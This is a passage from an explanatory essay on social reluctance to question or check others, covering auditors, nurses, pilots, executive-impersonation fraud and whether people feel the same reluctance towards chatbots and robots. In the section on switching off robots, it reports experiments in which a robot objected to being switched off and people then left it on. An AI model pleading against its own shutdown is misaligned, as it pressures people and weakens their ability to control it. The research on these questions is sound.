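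The researchers also cite a study by Schwartz, Luce and Ariely in which dental patients chose more expensive treatment the longer they had known their dentist. That fits the idea that people who are close check each other least. But long-standing patients may just trust their dentists more, perhaps with good reason.

### Whether anyone punishes distrust

Krueger and colleagues object to Dunning's account, arguing that if people owed strangers trust and always gave it, they would be easy to exploit. They add that if trusting were a general social norm, third parties would punish people who broke it, and the evidence suggests that third parties don't.

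*Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not* (Bicchieri, Xiao and Muldoon, 2011) asked participants whether most people would punish each player in a trust game. Most participants expected punishment for someone who kept all the money after being trusted, but not for someone who refused to trust. The answer was the same whether the players were strangers or friends.

Bicchieri and colleagues measured punishment as a fine, but people have easier ways to show disapproval. Macko and Malawski (2021), in *Is trusting a norm?*, also found that participants didn't want to fine distrustful players, but wondered whether participants would avoid such players instead. In their first experiment, 116 people said how much they would like to work with a player whose past choices they knew, compared with a stranger. They preferred players who had handed over money to those who had kept it. A second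 experiment with 270 people was less conclusive, as only men who understood the game well preferred a stranger to a player who had trusted nobody.

How people interpret the choice also seems to matter. Macko (2020) described the same game to observers as either a decision about trust or an investment. When observers thought of keeping the money as distrust, they were more inclined to avoid the player who did it and expected to enjoy working with that player less. Dana might therefore cause less offence if her question looked like part of preparing a report rather than a judgement on her colleague. *The detrimental effects of no trust*, by Schutter, van Dijk and colleagues (2021), also reports that actively deciding not to trust someone provokes stronger emotional and behavioural reactions than withholding trust by doing nothing. If the same is true at work, Dana would cause more offence by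 recalling the report after it had gone out than by not having signed it yet.

Krueger and colleagues accept a weaker version of the norm. Observers think people who trust are more moral, though not more competent, so trusting can improve a person's reputation. The benefit disappears when there are strong reasons for suspicion, because someone who trusts anyway and gets cheated looks like a fool.

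Their objection counts against a strict duty to trust, but Dunning's results don't require one, since 46 per cent of people kept their money when the odds were 46 per cent. A person can also feel obliged to trust a stranger, and guilty about refusing, even if nobody would fine them for it. The fear of giving offence may therefore be larger than the likely penalty.

Habit is a more serious rival explanation. Krueger and colleagues describe a view that evolution and culture have ingrained some forms of cooperation so deeply that they are people's first response. People may hand over money because trusting usually works out, without thinking about the other player's character. A lottery wouldn't trigger that habit, so habit could explain the gap between 54 and 29 per cent. It might also explain why trust collapsed in Dunning's altered games, if the changes made them feel less like dealing with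 a person. Habit is a weaker explanation for the guilt and anxiety that participants reported, since people don't usually feel guilty about breaking a habit unless they think they ought to keep it.

### Whether advisers really take offence

Doctors give mixed signals about how they react to doubt. The American Medical Association's *Second opinions are a good idea—but there are caveats* treats a second opinion as part of a patient's right to decide, but warns that doctors may feel the patient is questioning their judgement. Cedars-Sinai's *Will My Doctor Be Offended by a Second Opinion?* (2026) says that most doctors support second opinions and often encourage them, but the Los Angeles hospital sells second opinions, so it has a reason to reassure patients.

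Experiments on advisers suggest that the fear has some basis. Across nine studies, Blunden, Logg and colleagues (2019) found in *Seeker beware* that advisers thought less of people who ignored their advice, and that experts reacted most strongly. This result needs some caution because one co-author, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations, which she denies, of data fraud in other work. Many Co-Authors' *Paper #33*, part of a project that traces the origin of the data in her joint papers, covers these nine studies.

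Spassova and Palmeira (2026), in *Offended by the algorithm*, studied the newer practice of checking an adviser by asking an AI. They ran four experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants. Participants in the first had worked as advisers, and those in the other three imagined being advisers, in fields such as travel, finance and nutrition. All of them read about a client who had received their advice and also consulted someone or something else.

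In the travel experiment, participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip, only for the client to book it through another travel agent. Half of them read that the other agent was an AI. In the scenario, the client came back a few months later to book a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client if the other agent had been an AI. Both groups had lost the first booking, so that loss can't explain the difference.

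*Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) reports that advisers in all four experiments were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted an AI than with those who had consulted another person. They also thought the AI users were less competent and less warm. The reaction persisted even when the client had used the AI only for background information or to supplement the adviser's work. In *Revealed*, Monash University's announcement of the research, Spassova explains that advisers see AI as far inferior to themselves, so they feel insulted when a client puts them in the same category.

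The patients worried about suggesting that the doctor was biased, whereas these advisers objected to being compared with a machine. A client may therefore offend an adviser without doubting the adviser's honesty at all. If Dana asked a chatbot to check a figure that her colleague had worked out, she might offend him more than if she asked another colleague, even if she saw the chatbot as a quick and neutral check.

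The experiments used imagined clients, so they can't show how much effort real advisers would withdraw. They also don't show whether the offence fades once an adviser knows a client well, as Spassova suspects it might, or whether people accurately predict how much offence a check will cause. Testing those predictions would require asking clients how an adviser would react to a particular check, then measuring how the adviser did react.

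Spassova advises clients not to tell their advisers they have consulted an AI, especially when the relationship is new. Keeping the check private works as long as the AI's advice matches the adviser's. If it doesn't, a client who wants the adviser to explain the difference has to raise the doubt openly.

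## Do professional checkers hold back for social reasons?

An auditor should find it easier to ask for proof than Dana does. Companies pay auditors to test their accounts, professional standards require auditors to be sceptical, and a finance manager has little reason to take an auditor's question personally. If auditors hold back anyway, people whose jobs give them less licence to ask probably hold back too. Auditing also suits experiments, because researchers can plant a discrepancy in a set of accounts and count who asks about it.

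### Junior auditors and senior clients

Auditors in their first two years ask clients many of the questions in an audit. Bennett and Hatfield (2013), in *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management*, surveyed a group of these auditors about their work at clients' offices. The group had 28 auditors, with an average of 15 months in the job, according to Cahyonowati and Darsono (2015), in *Pengaruh Auditor-Client Social Mismatch dan Tipe Supervisor Terhadap Kualitas Audit*. The auditors questioned clients about twice a day, and two-thirds of their dealings were with controllers (the heads of a company's accounting department) or other managers and directors, who they thought knew more about accounting than they did. Every auditor surveyed had met with a client who seemed annoyed at the interruption, according to IFAC's *The Impact of the Social Mismatch between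 Young Staff Auditors*, a research summary from the international accountants' federation.

Bennett and Hatfield staged an audit to find out whether this stops auditors from asking. The participants were graduate students who had worked in accounting for at least one busy season. They compared a company's records with letters from its customers and had to explain the discrepancies. The company's controller had information they might need, and they could choose whether to ask him for it. A former chief financial officer and a recently retired accountant played client managers, according to the University of Massachusetts's Isenberg School of Management.

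Some participants dealt with a controller of about their own age and experience, and 83 per cent of them chose to meet him and ask questions. When the controller was older and more experienced, only 35 per cent did. In a third version, the older controller also tried to undermine the auditor with remarks such as "I'm not sure why you would ask this question," but this made no further difference. When participants could email the older controller instead of meeting him, 69 per cent asked for more evidence.

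Effort can't explain the drop from 83 to 35 per cent, since a meeting with an older controller takes no longer to arrange than one with a younger controller. Nor does trust in the older man's records explain why participants were more willing to email him than to visit him. Embarrassment fits both results. An email still shows the controller that he is being checked, but the auditor can draft it in private and doesn't have to watch his reaction. Email is also more convenient than a meeting, which may account for part of the rise to 69 per cent. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that social discomfort stops professionals from checking, because the participants did the same task each time and their behaviour changed with the person they had to ask.

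Later work supports the result for email. In *The Influence of Communication Medium on Professional Skepticism in Auditor-Client Interactions*, Hawkins (2025) compared email with chat, video and face-to-face meetings, and found that auditors were most sceptical by email. Auditors and clients can't see each other in text chat either, so having time to think may matter more than not being seen. Anxious auditors also seem to prefer email. In Case Western Reserve University's *The Role of Communication Mode in Auditor-Client Interactions*, most staff auditors said they would normally rather meet clients in person, but those who preferred email reported more anxiety about dealing with clients.

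About half of the participants who hadn't collected all the evidence also wrote up their findings in a vague or inappropriate way, which Bennett and Hatfield think would make a reviewer less likely to notice the missing evidence. Similarly, Dana's client would see the same signature on the supplier report whether or not Dana had asked about the 2 per cent.

### Two Indonesian versions

Annisya and Kiswara (2014), in *Efek Ketidak Cocokan Sosial antara Staf Audit dan Manajemen Klien*, repeated the study in Indonesia with a questionnaire. They asked 90 auditors whether they would request more evidence from a client manager in an imagined audit. Fifty of the auditors came from private accounting firms and 40 from a government audit agency. In their abstract, Annisya and Kiswara conclude that a mismatch in age and experience generally made no difference, but their figures for the two groups tell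 another story:

| Auditors who would ask for more evidence | Older, more experienced manager | Manager of similar age and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 6 of 25 (24%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Government agency | 16 of 20 (80%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Both together | 22 of 45 (49%) | 28 of 45 (62%) |

The private auditors behaved much like Bennett and Hatfield's participants, while the government auditors did the reverse. Combining the groups cancels most of the difference, and the rest is small enough to be due to chance. Annisya and Kiswara conclude that both groups preferred to ask junior managers, but the government auditors did the opposite.

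They don't explain the reversal. One possibility is that government auditors have the state's authority behind them, so a senior manager has less power over them than over a private firm that needs his business. In Brown and Levinson's formula, that would lower the score for power. This could explain why seniority didn't deter government auditors, but not why they asked junior managers so much less. Perhaps the auditors thought senior managers were more likely to know the answers. The study had 20 people in each cell and used an imagined audit, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

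The private auditors also said they would ask an intimidating manager less often than a neutral one, whereas intimidation made no difference in Bennett and Hatfield's experiment. Eighteen of 25 private auditors chose email for the senior manager, compared with two of 25 for the junior one.

Cahyonowati and Darsono ran a smaller experiment with 32 Indonesian accounting students, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to collect the evidence an audit needed. The average was 4.12 when the controller was their equal and 3.06 when he was older and more expert. Half the students had read that a strict supervisor would review their work and judge them only on the evidence they collected. The others expected a more relaxed supervisor, who would also consider qualities such as teamwork. The type of supervisor made no measurable difference, but with only seven to nine students in each condition,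 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students also already knew the person running it, so they may have given the answers they thought that person wanted.

### Clients who make checking unpleasant

None of these experiments established what the silent auditors privately thought. The University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study* describes four studies, published in 2025, in which the university's accounting researchers Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus examined both what auditors thought and what they did. The studies looked at uncooperative clients, meaning those who answer slowly, hand over disorganised evidence, limit their availability or behave aggressively. Auditors rated these clients as riskier than cooperative ones but scrutinised them less.

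We would expect this pattern if auditors notice a problem, think it matters and still hold back. Ricci said that young auditors pick up on suspicious behaviour but are "anxious about following up on their instincts". When the researchers shielded auditors from direct contact with the client, the auditors still saw uncooperative clients as riskier, but the bad behaviour no longer deterred them from investigating.

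Anxiety may not be the only reason checkers hold back. When a client replies slowly and sends disorganised files, each question takes longer, so checking is more work as well as more socially uncomfortable. Shielding could help by reducing either the work or the discomfort.

Ricci and Rimkus also found in one experiment that experienced client managers who were deliberately misreporting their finances were more likely to be uncooperative. The managers correctly expected that being difficult would deter auditors, even though it looked suspicious. The invoice assistant's user may be doing something similar when he demands payment within the hour.

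Pleasant clients can distort an auditor's judgement too. *Client Likeability in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* (2018) summarises two studies in which auditors thought fraud was more likely when they disliked a client and less likely when they liked one. A dishonest manager could therefore use charm to make auditors less suspicious, or hostility to make them less willing to act on their suspicions.

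*The influence of client incivility and coping strategies on audit professionals' judgments* (Mokhtar, Bauer and Hillison, 2025) examined rudeness, first by surveying 70 auditors of all ranks in Canada and the United States. Mokhtar, the lead researcher, reports in *Rudeness is hurting auditors' ability to protect the public* (2025) that 77 per cent had met clients who rudely told them how to do their job or questioned their procedures. More than half had been ignored or met with hostility when they approached a client, and a third said a client had bullied them.

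The researchers then gave 114 experienced auditors a scenario in which a client wanted to reduce the recorded value of his stock, based on weak assumptions. Auditors who read about a rude client were less likely to say they would challenge him. Prompting them to cope actively, for example by bringing in a senior colleague, largely restored their willingness. The results for passive coping, such as venting or trying to accept the situation, were inconclusive.

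Mokhtar attributes the drop to emotional distress interfering with the auditors' judgement. If that is right, rudeness may make people worse at deciding whether a doubt deserves action, as well as discouraging them from voicing doubts they still have. Ricci and Rimkus's auditors, by contrast, judged the risk well but failed to act on it. The coping result fits either explanation, because a senior colleague can calm an upset junior or take over the awkward conversation.

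Rudeness made a difference here but not in Bennett and Hatfield's experiment, perhaps because their older controller deterred most participants before he said anything unkind. The two studies also measured different acts, and asking a client for information is milder than telling him that his accounting is wrong.

Christine Gimbar, Melissa Carlisle and Greg Jenkins interviewed staff auditors at large and regional firms, all of whom had stories about negative or hostile clients. Herbold (2023) reports in *What Drives Difficult Auditor-Client Interactions?* that some delayed contact with difficult clients or avoided them. Nearly half admitted to "ghost ticking", which means recording a task as done without doing it. The first two interviewees brought it up while talking about avoiding clients. But auditors may also ghost tick because they are busy or think the work is unimportant, and Gimbar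 suggests that some tell themselves their part of the audit is low risk. The interviews can't show how much ghost ticking is due to awkwardness.

### How much clients resent being doubted

One of Gimbar's interviewees said that a single controller might answer 80 per cent of an auditor's questions, with "no one else to go to" if the two didn't get on. An auditor who upsets that controller could lose more evidence later than she gains from one awkward question. If clients do retaliate, holding back might be sensible as well as polite.

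*Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will* (Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 137 office workers who had dealt with auditors. Participants imagined managing a company that makes computer processors. An auditor suspected that its older processors were worth less than the accounts showed, and participants had to persuade him otherwise or lose their bonus. He asked everyone the same seven questions, but some participants read that this was many more than auditors had asked in previous years, and others that it was many fewer.

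Afterwards, participants rated six statements such as "Joe made me angry", for a total score between 6 and 54. Some of those who faced more questions than usual had first heard Joe say something to soften the effect.

| What participants experienced | Average ill will |
|---|---|
| Fewer questions than usual | 22.18 |
| More questions than usual | 27.15 |
| More questions, after an apology for the trouble | 24.26 |
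| More questions, after a remark that auditing standards require them | 24.48 |
| More questions, after a compliment on how well the participant knew the company | 22.16 |

Scepticism caused resentment, and only the compliment reduced it by a statistically significant amount. That fits Pinker's point about matching remedies to threats, since only the compliment addresses the hint that the manager doesn't know his own stock. But the three remedies had similar scores, and a test across all the high-scepticism conditions found no significant difference, so the experiment doesn't show that compliments work better than apologies.

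The resentment had modest effects. Eutsler and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to recommend changing auditors, on a nine-point scale, and how many of ten pieces of evidence they would send to Joe, with a 15-second wait for each piece sent. The researchers estimated that the five extra points of ill will raised the likelihood of recommending a change by about a third of a point and reduced the evidence sent by about a fifth of one document. In a second experiment with 183 people, ill will again made participants more likely to recommend changing auditors but had no significant effect on the evidence they sent. On these figures, an auditor who keeps quiet to protect her supply of evidence probably gives up more than she saves.

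The second experiment also varied whether the participants' own evidence supported the company's accounts. A sceptical Joe raised ill will from 21.43 to 26.37 when the evidence supported the accounts, but participants who faced him with unsupportive evidence scored only 23.63. Eutsler and colleagues think that people with a weak case expect hard questions, so they are less offended by them. The clients most annoyed by a check may therefore be the honest ones. But Ricci and Rimkus found that dishonest managers can be difficult on purpose, so annoyance is a poor guide to whether a check was justified.

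Treating clients considerately may improve the audit. *How Auditors' Client Service Affects Managers' Cooperation with Auditor Evidence Requests* (2025) covers two experiments in which auditors interrupted managers less and communicated better. Those managers replied sooner and handed over more evidence, including evidence against the accounting they preferred.

For senior auditors, doubting a client can also cost money. In a study described by the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, highly experienced auditors scrutinised aggressive accounting less when they were under pressure from the client or their own firm. In one version, the client explicitly linked the auditors' future work to a successful merger. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe found that companies avoid audit offices with a reputation for reporting serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, according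 to *It Turns Out Clients Really Don't Like It*, an article in the trade publication Going Concern. These findings concern lost fees, which can keep people quiet even if they feel no embarrassment. Bennett and Hatfield's experiment is better evidence about awkwardness because its participants had no fees to lose.

### An order over the telephone

A client can be unpleasant to an auditor, but he can't give her orders. The invoice assistant's user claims to be the finance director, so questioning him also delays an instruction. A famous hospital experiment examined a similar situation.

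In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone nurses at American hospitals, posing as a doctor they didn't know. He told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules forbade nurses to take such orders by telephone. The pills were harmless, and an observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient. Of 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

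People often cite the study as evidence of obedience, which is hard to separate from social cost here. A nurse who complied may have felt bound to follow a doctor's orders, assumed that he knew a reason for the dose, or wanted to avoid the embarrassment of challenging him. About half of those who complied said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the excessive dose, so they had no concern about it to hold back. The experiment didn't test whether nurses would question the order if they could do so without embarrassment, as Bennett and Hatfield's auditors could by email.

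Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). They used Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. A nurse who knows the drug is more likely to notice the error, and can ask a colleague without the doctor finding out. Both changes should therefore reduce compliance, but the researchers made them together, and nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the decade between the studies. The comparison shows that compliance depends heavily on circumstances, but not how much of it is due to awkwardness.

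### Softened warnings in the cockpit

Unlike the nurses, who could think after putting down the telephone, an airline's first officer sits next to the captain and may have only seconds to object. As an Air Florida jet accelerated for take-off in snowy Washington in January 1982, its first officer noticed that the engine instruments looked wrong and said so more than once. After the captain disagreed, he replied, "Naw, I don't think that's right. Ah, maybe it is." Ice had caused the instruments to show more thrust than the engines were producing. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

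The linguist Charlotte Linde studied cockpit recordings in *The Quantitative Study of Communicative Success* (1988). She found that crew members softened their speech more when addressing a superior, and that their colleagues were less likely to take up a softened suggestion. This matches the weakness of hints in Dana's case. But we can't tell from recordings whether crew members soften a suggestion out of politeness or because they are less sure of it, and a captain may ignore it because the speaker seems unsure.

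Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu partly avoided this problem by giving pilots the same written situations. In one, the weather radar shows a storm ahead and the other pilot hasn't changed course. Captains tended to choose commands, while first officers tended to choose hints, even though they had no more reason than the captains to be uncertain about the storm. Politeness may not fully explain the difference, because captains have the authority to give commands and first officers don't. When asked which wordings would work best, both ranks favoured ones that treated the problem as the whole crew's responsibility, such as saying that "we" need to turn.

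In a 1994 review, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 major airline accidents in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. This category combines pilots who missed the mistake with pilots who noticed it and said too little, and workload or fatigue can cause either failure. The board also reviewed only accidents, so the figure doesn't measure how often crews keep quiet on flights that land safely.

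### Payments to a false boss

Fraudsters exploit the same reluctance when they pose as executives. This is one form of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a business contact or take over the contact's account to obtain a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about such fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. The total overstates executive impersonation because the contact is often a supplier rather than a boss, but it also leaves out unreported frauds.

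These figures don't show why employees paid. Some may have doubted the request and felt unable to question a director, but others must have found the email convincing, been in a hurry, or followed an instruction that looked like dozens of real ones. To estimate how often reluctance to question a director played a part, investigators would need to ask employees whether they had suspected anything before paying, and allow for hindsight in their answers.

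In a well-known case from early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Hong Kong police, he suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues, but all of them were AI-generated fakes. The call overcame his suspicion, and he sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers.

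Embarrassment doesn't explain this loss very well, because the employee received what looked like confirmation, though it came from the fraudsters. If the invoice assistant asks its user to confirm the new bank account, a fraudster will gladly confirm it. Comparing the account with the one on file, or contacting the supplier through details the firm already holds, gives the fraudster no chance to answer for someone else.

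## Do people feel the same reluctance towards an AI?

The chatbot got the lowest of the invented scores for Dana's questions on the assumption that it has no face to lose, but people may treat it as though it does. An influential theory has held since the 1990s that people are automatically polite to computers, even when they know that a computer can't take offence.

### Rating a computer to its face

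People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer and then answered questions about its performance, either on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher and less varied ratings than the other two groups did. A second study, also with 30 people, found the same for computers that used a voice.

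This work helped establish the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people apply social rules to a machine without thinking, as long as it gives enough social cues, such as using language. According to the theory, human brains evolved when only living things, mostly other people, behaved socially, so brains have no automatic way to treat a machine's social cues differently. The theory predicts the effect in everyone, including people who use computers every day.

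Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated a version that Nass's group published in 1994. She recruited 132 people, mostly in their early twenties, through Radboud University in the Netherlands. A desktop computer taught them 20 facts about American culture, gave them a quiz and told everyone they had answered 8 of the 12 questions correctly. It also praised its own teaching, which made the polite answer obvious. Participants then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful" and "competent", using either the same computer or an identical one next door.

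| Average rating | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (20 people) | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication (132 people) | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar suggests that people react socially only to technology that is new to them. The original participants used computers daily, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was new to them. By 2022, desktop computers were familiar.

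She also suggests that, because people now expect computers to share data, participants who moved next door may have assumed the first computer could get their answers and been polite as well. The ratings fit this idea a little, since both groups in the replication scored about the same as the polite group in the original. But the two experiments took place decades apart in different countries, and the later participants may have liked the lesson more. The original result could also have been partly luck, because it came from only ten people per group.

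### Whether chatbots still count as new

If Heyselaar is right, it matters whether conversational models are still new. They are familiar to the hundreds of millions of people who use them, but their abilities keep changing, and they give far more social cues than a desktop program that referred to itself as "this computer".

Her explanation is hard to apply because she doesn't measure novelty separately from the effect. In her review of earlier studies, she treats robots as new in 2016, when people responded socially to a lost robot, and as no longer new in 2021, when another study found no effect. She treats a text chatbot as no longer new in 2003. If a technology's novelty is judged only after seeing how people reacted to it, novelty can explain any result.

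Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue instead that people with enough experience develop separate habits for dealing with machines, and follow them as unthinkingly as the habits they use with other people. A regular user might therefore thank a chatbot and then contradict it more bluntly than they would a colleague. This makes manners a poor guide to reluctance, although most studies of chatbots measure manners.

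### Manners towards chatbots

The widely cited figure that people are 14.5 per cent less polite to chatbots than to human agents comes from *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025). Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, had an AI model score customers' messages to both from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The score for politeness and formality was 14.5 per cent higher in messages to people. Their grammar was also slightly better, but the two sets of messages were about equally clear, informative and emotional.

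*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) describes the same result as users being 14.5 per cent less polite to AI. But if messages to people scored 14.5 per cent higher than messages to the chatbot, the chatbot messages scored about 12.7 per cent lower. The gap could also be small in absolute terms. If messages to the chatbot averaged 2 out of 5, for example, those to people would average about 2.3. The paper notes that the comparison covers only the first message a user sends. The comparison also treats formality as politeness, and customers who reached a human agent may have differed from those who reached a chatbot.

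Other conversation records suggest that most users make little effort to be polite. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. An AI classifier labelled the user's tone blunt in 81.5 per cent of them, polite in 5.6 per cent and deferential in 0.4 per cent. But in a survey of 1,028 people in the US and UK, reported in Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, more than 55 per cent said they were consistently polite to AI. The two results may partly reflect different standards, since a classifier can label a request without a "please" blunt when the person who typed it considers it civil.

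Politeness may also fade as a conversation goes on. In *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025), 1,684 people completed a series of written tasks with an AI system. They became less polite over time, apart from a brief recovery at the start of the second task, and their politeness fell faster than in an existing set of conversations between people. But *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that chatbot users said "thank you" more often up to the fourth turn, while "please" became more common and then less common. The paper suggests that people start out as if typing into a search engine and only later treat the exchange as a conversation.

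Lazebnik and colleagues' results don't fit the novelty explanation very well either. After adjusting for other differences between participants, they found that daily users of AI were slightly more polite to it, whereas Heyselaar's theory implies they would be less polite.

*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Lumer and Buschmeier found that people reserve softening phrases for other people and are more direct with an AI. If this extends to requests for proof, Dana would ask her colleague whether he could possibly send the source, but tell the chatbot to show her the source.

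Even users who are polite to a chatbot may not be protecting its face. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) argues that chatbots have no face needs, so users don't have to be courteous to get their cooperation. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, quoted in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, sees politeness to AI as a sign of self-respect. Being polite for that reason won't stop someone from checking an answer, since they can still write "please show me your source".

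### Less fear of looking foolish

A check can also embarrass the person who makes it. Dana might hesitate to ask her colleague how he calculated a defect rate because she thinks she ought to know. People seem to feel less of this embarrassment when they ask an AI.

Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined needing advice about a problem such as credit card debt. Most preferred a human adviser when the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, but not when it came from frivolous spending. In another, participants wrote to a human or AI adviser about an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and were paid more if they disclosed more. They justified their behaviour 33 per cent of the time to the human and 15 per cent to the AI.

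These people were confessing to something rather than questioning the adviser, so the result is about saving their own face. It suggests Dana would find it easier to ask a chatbot a basic question, but it is little evidence of whether she would find it easier to tell the chatbot it was wrong. According to So, people lose this sense of safety if they think a person will eventually see what they wrote. If Dana's colleague can read her conversation with the chatbot, asking it may feel much like asking him.

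People who worry most about being judged may not get better at checking when they switch to AI. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, surveyed 501 students in China. Those with more social anxiety tended to see AI as more intelligent, and this perception helped explain the link between anxiety and trust in AI. Such students might find it easy to question a chatbot but see less reason to. But the survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show what caused what.

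None of this research measures insinuation anxiety, and apparently nobody has measured it in people dealing with an AI. A direct test could have a chatbot disclose an interest, such as a commission on the product it recommends, and ask users how uncomfortable they feel about refusing. The nearest comparison is *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), in which participants discussed a decision with either a person or a language model. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's advice nor the person's changed what they did when money was at stake. Since even the human advisers had no effect, the experiment can't show whether people find an AI's advice easier to refuse.

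### Switching off and hitting robots

People sometimes hesitate to act against a machine. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with a robot, then had the chance to switch it off. Those whose robot objected were more likely to leave it on.

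People hesitated longest when a robot that had behaved like a machine suddenly objected. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the longest hesitation to follow a friendly, humanlike conversation. They suggest that the robot's emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of it. If so, people hesitated partly out of surprise rather than consideration for the robot.

They also describe an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, in which people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made agreeable or intelligent suggestions during a game. This is closer to Dana's situation, because the robot had earned some goodwill by being useful. But people who hesitate often go ahead. When Bartneck's group repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim, every participant gave it the maximum electric shock, compared with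 40 per cent in Milgram's version with a person. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, three participants refused when a researcher told them to hit a robot, but most did not protest, and most hesitated for less than 25 seconds.

The people in these last two experiments were following a researcher's instructions, so they might have been gentler if left to decide for themselves. Hurting a robot or switching it off is also very different from doubting what it says, and someone who feels sorry for a robot that begs to stay on could still have no trouble telling it that its sums are wrong.

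### When users spot an error

Records of real conversations show how people correct a chatbot when no researcher has asked them to. For his master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for users who repeatedly objected to an error. He found 24 such conversations and analysed six closely.

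Some users softened their corrections as they might with a person. When ChatGPT gave the wrong catalogue number for an asteroid, one wrote, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Another user followed a link and got a page-not-found error, but told the chatbot, "I think that link is wrong." The user had little reason to be unsure, so the "I think" looks like politeness. After two more broken links, the same user called the chatbot "mister" and complained that having a robot was supposed to make life easier.

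Others were much blunter. One told the chatbot that its lyrics to a hymn were wrong but didn't supply the right ones. Another asked about a Canadian court case and got an account of the wrong events. The user first repeated only the name of the case, like a listener asking "Who?" When that failed, they left the conversation and started a new one 29 seconds later. After a third wrong account, they wrote "that is incorrect" and explained what the case was about. According to research that Erdal cites, people rarely correct each other this flatly.

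These examples show that users can feel some pull to be polite and still correct the chatbot. They can't show how often this happens, because Erdal searched for words such as "wrong" and for repeated apologies from the chatbot. His search would have missed users who noticed an error and said nothing.

Shao and colleagues studied a much larger group and found what they call friction, meaning anything that slowed a user's progress, in 49.7 per cent of conversations. Users took active steps to fix the problem in 78.7 per cent of those cases, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing information. The friction led to clarification, improvement or learning 81.5 per cent of the time when users challenged the model's reasoning, and 76.8 per cent of the time when they corrected a factual error. But people who challenge a model often already know what is wrong, so others may not have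 the same success. An AI classifier also labelled these outcomes without establishing that the final answers were right.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and found them in 63 per cent. In 79 per cent of the failures, the user gave no open sign that anything had gone wrong. This seems to be the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found, but both results can be right. Shao and colleagues looked at what users did once a conversation had visibly run into trouble, whereas Potts and Sudhof also included wrong answers that users accepted and conversations that users left.

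An important difference between a chatbot and a colleague is that people can easily leave a chatbot. Sixty-three per cent of Potts and Sudhof's conversations contained only one message from the user, who had no reason to return to say that the answer was useless. In conversations with more than one message, the share of silent failures fell to 50 per cent. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models. These models failed less often, but by Potts and Sudhof's measure most of their failures were still silent. The original users never saw the new answers, so this result doesn't show whether people now speak up more.

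As with Dana's silence, we can't tell from the chat logs whether a particular user missed the error, thought it trivial or held back out of politeness. But politeness is probably the least common reason, since most people write bluntly to chatbots and readily correct errors they notice.

People seem to take more care when the stakes are higher. In Shao and colleagues' data, users took the answer unchanged in 21 per cent of conversations about trivial private tasks and 13 per cent of those about high-stakes ones. But for the most serious tasks, they reworked the answer less often than for moderately serious ones and asked for an explanation more often. Asking for an explanation can be a check, but users may also ask because they already accept the answer and want to understand it. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most.

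### Does it matter whether users see a mind?

If Dunning and colleagues are right that people trust strangers out of respect for their character, users who think of an AI as a tool should feel little awkwardness about doubting it. Users who believe it has a mind, and especially that it tries to be honest, should feel more awkward about doubting it.

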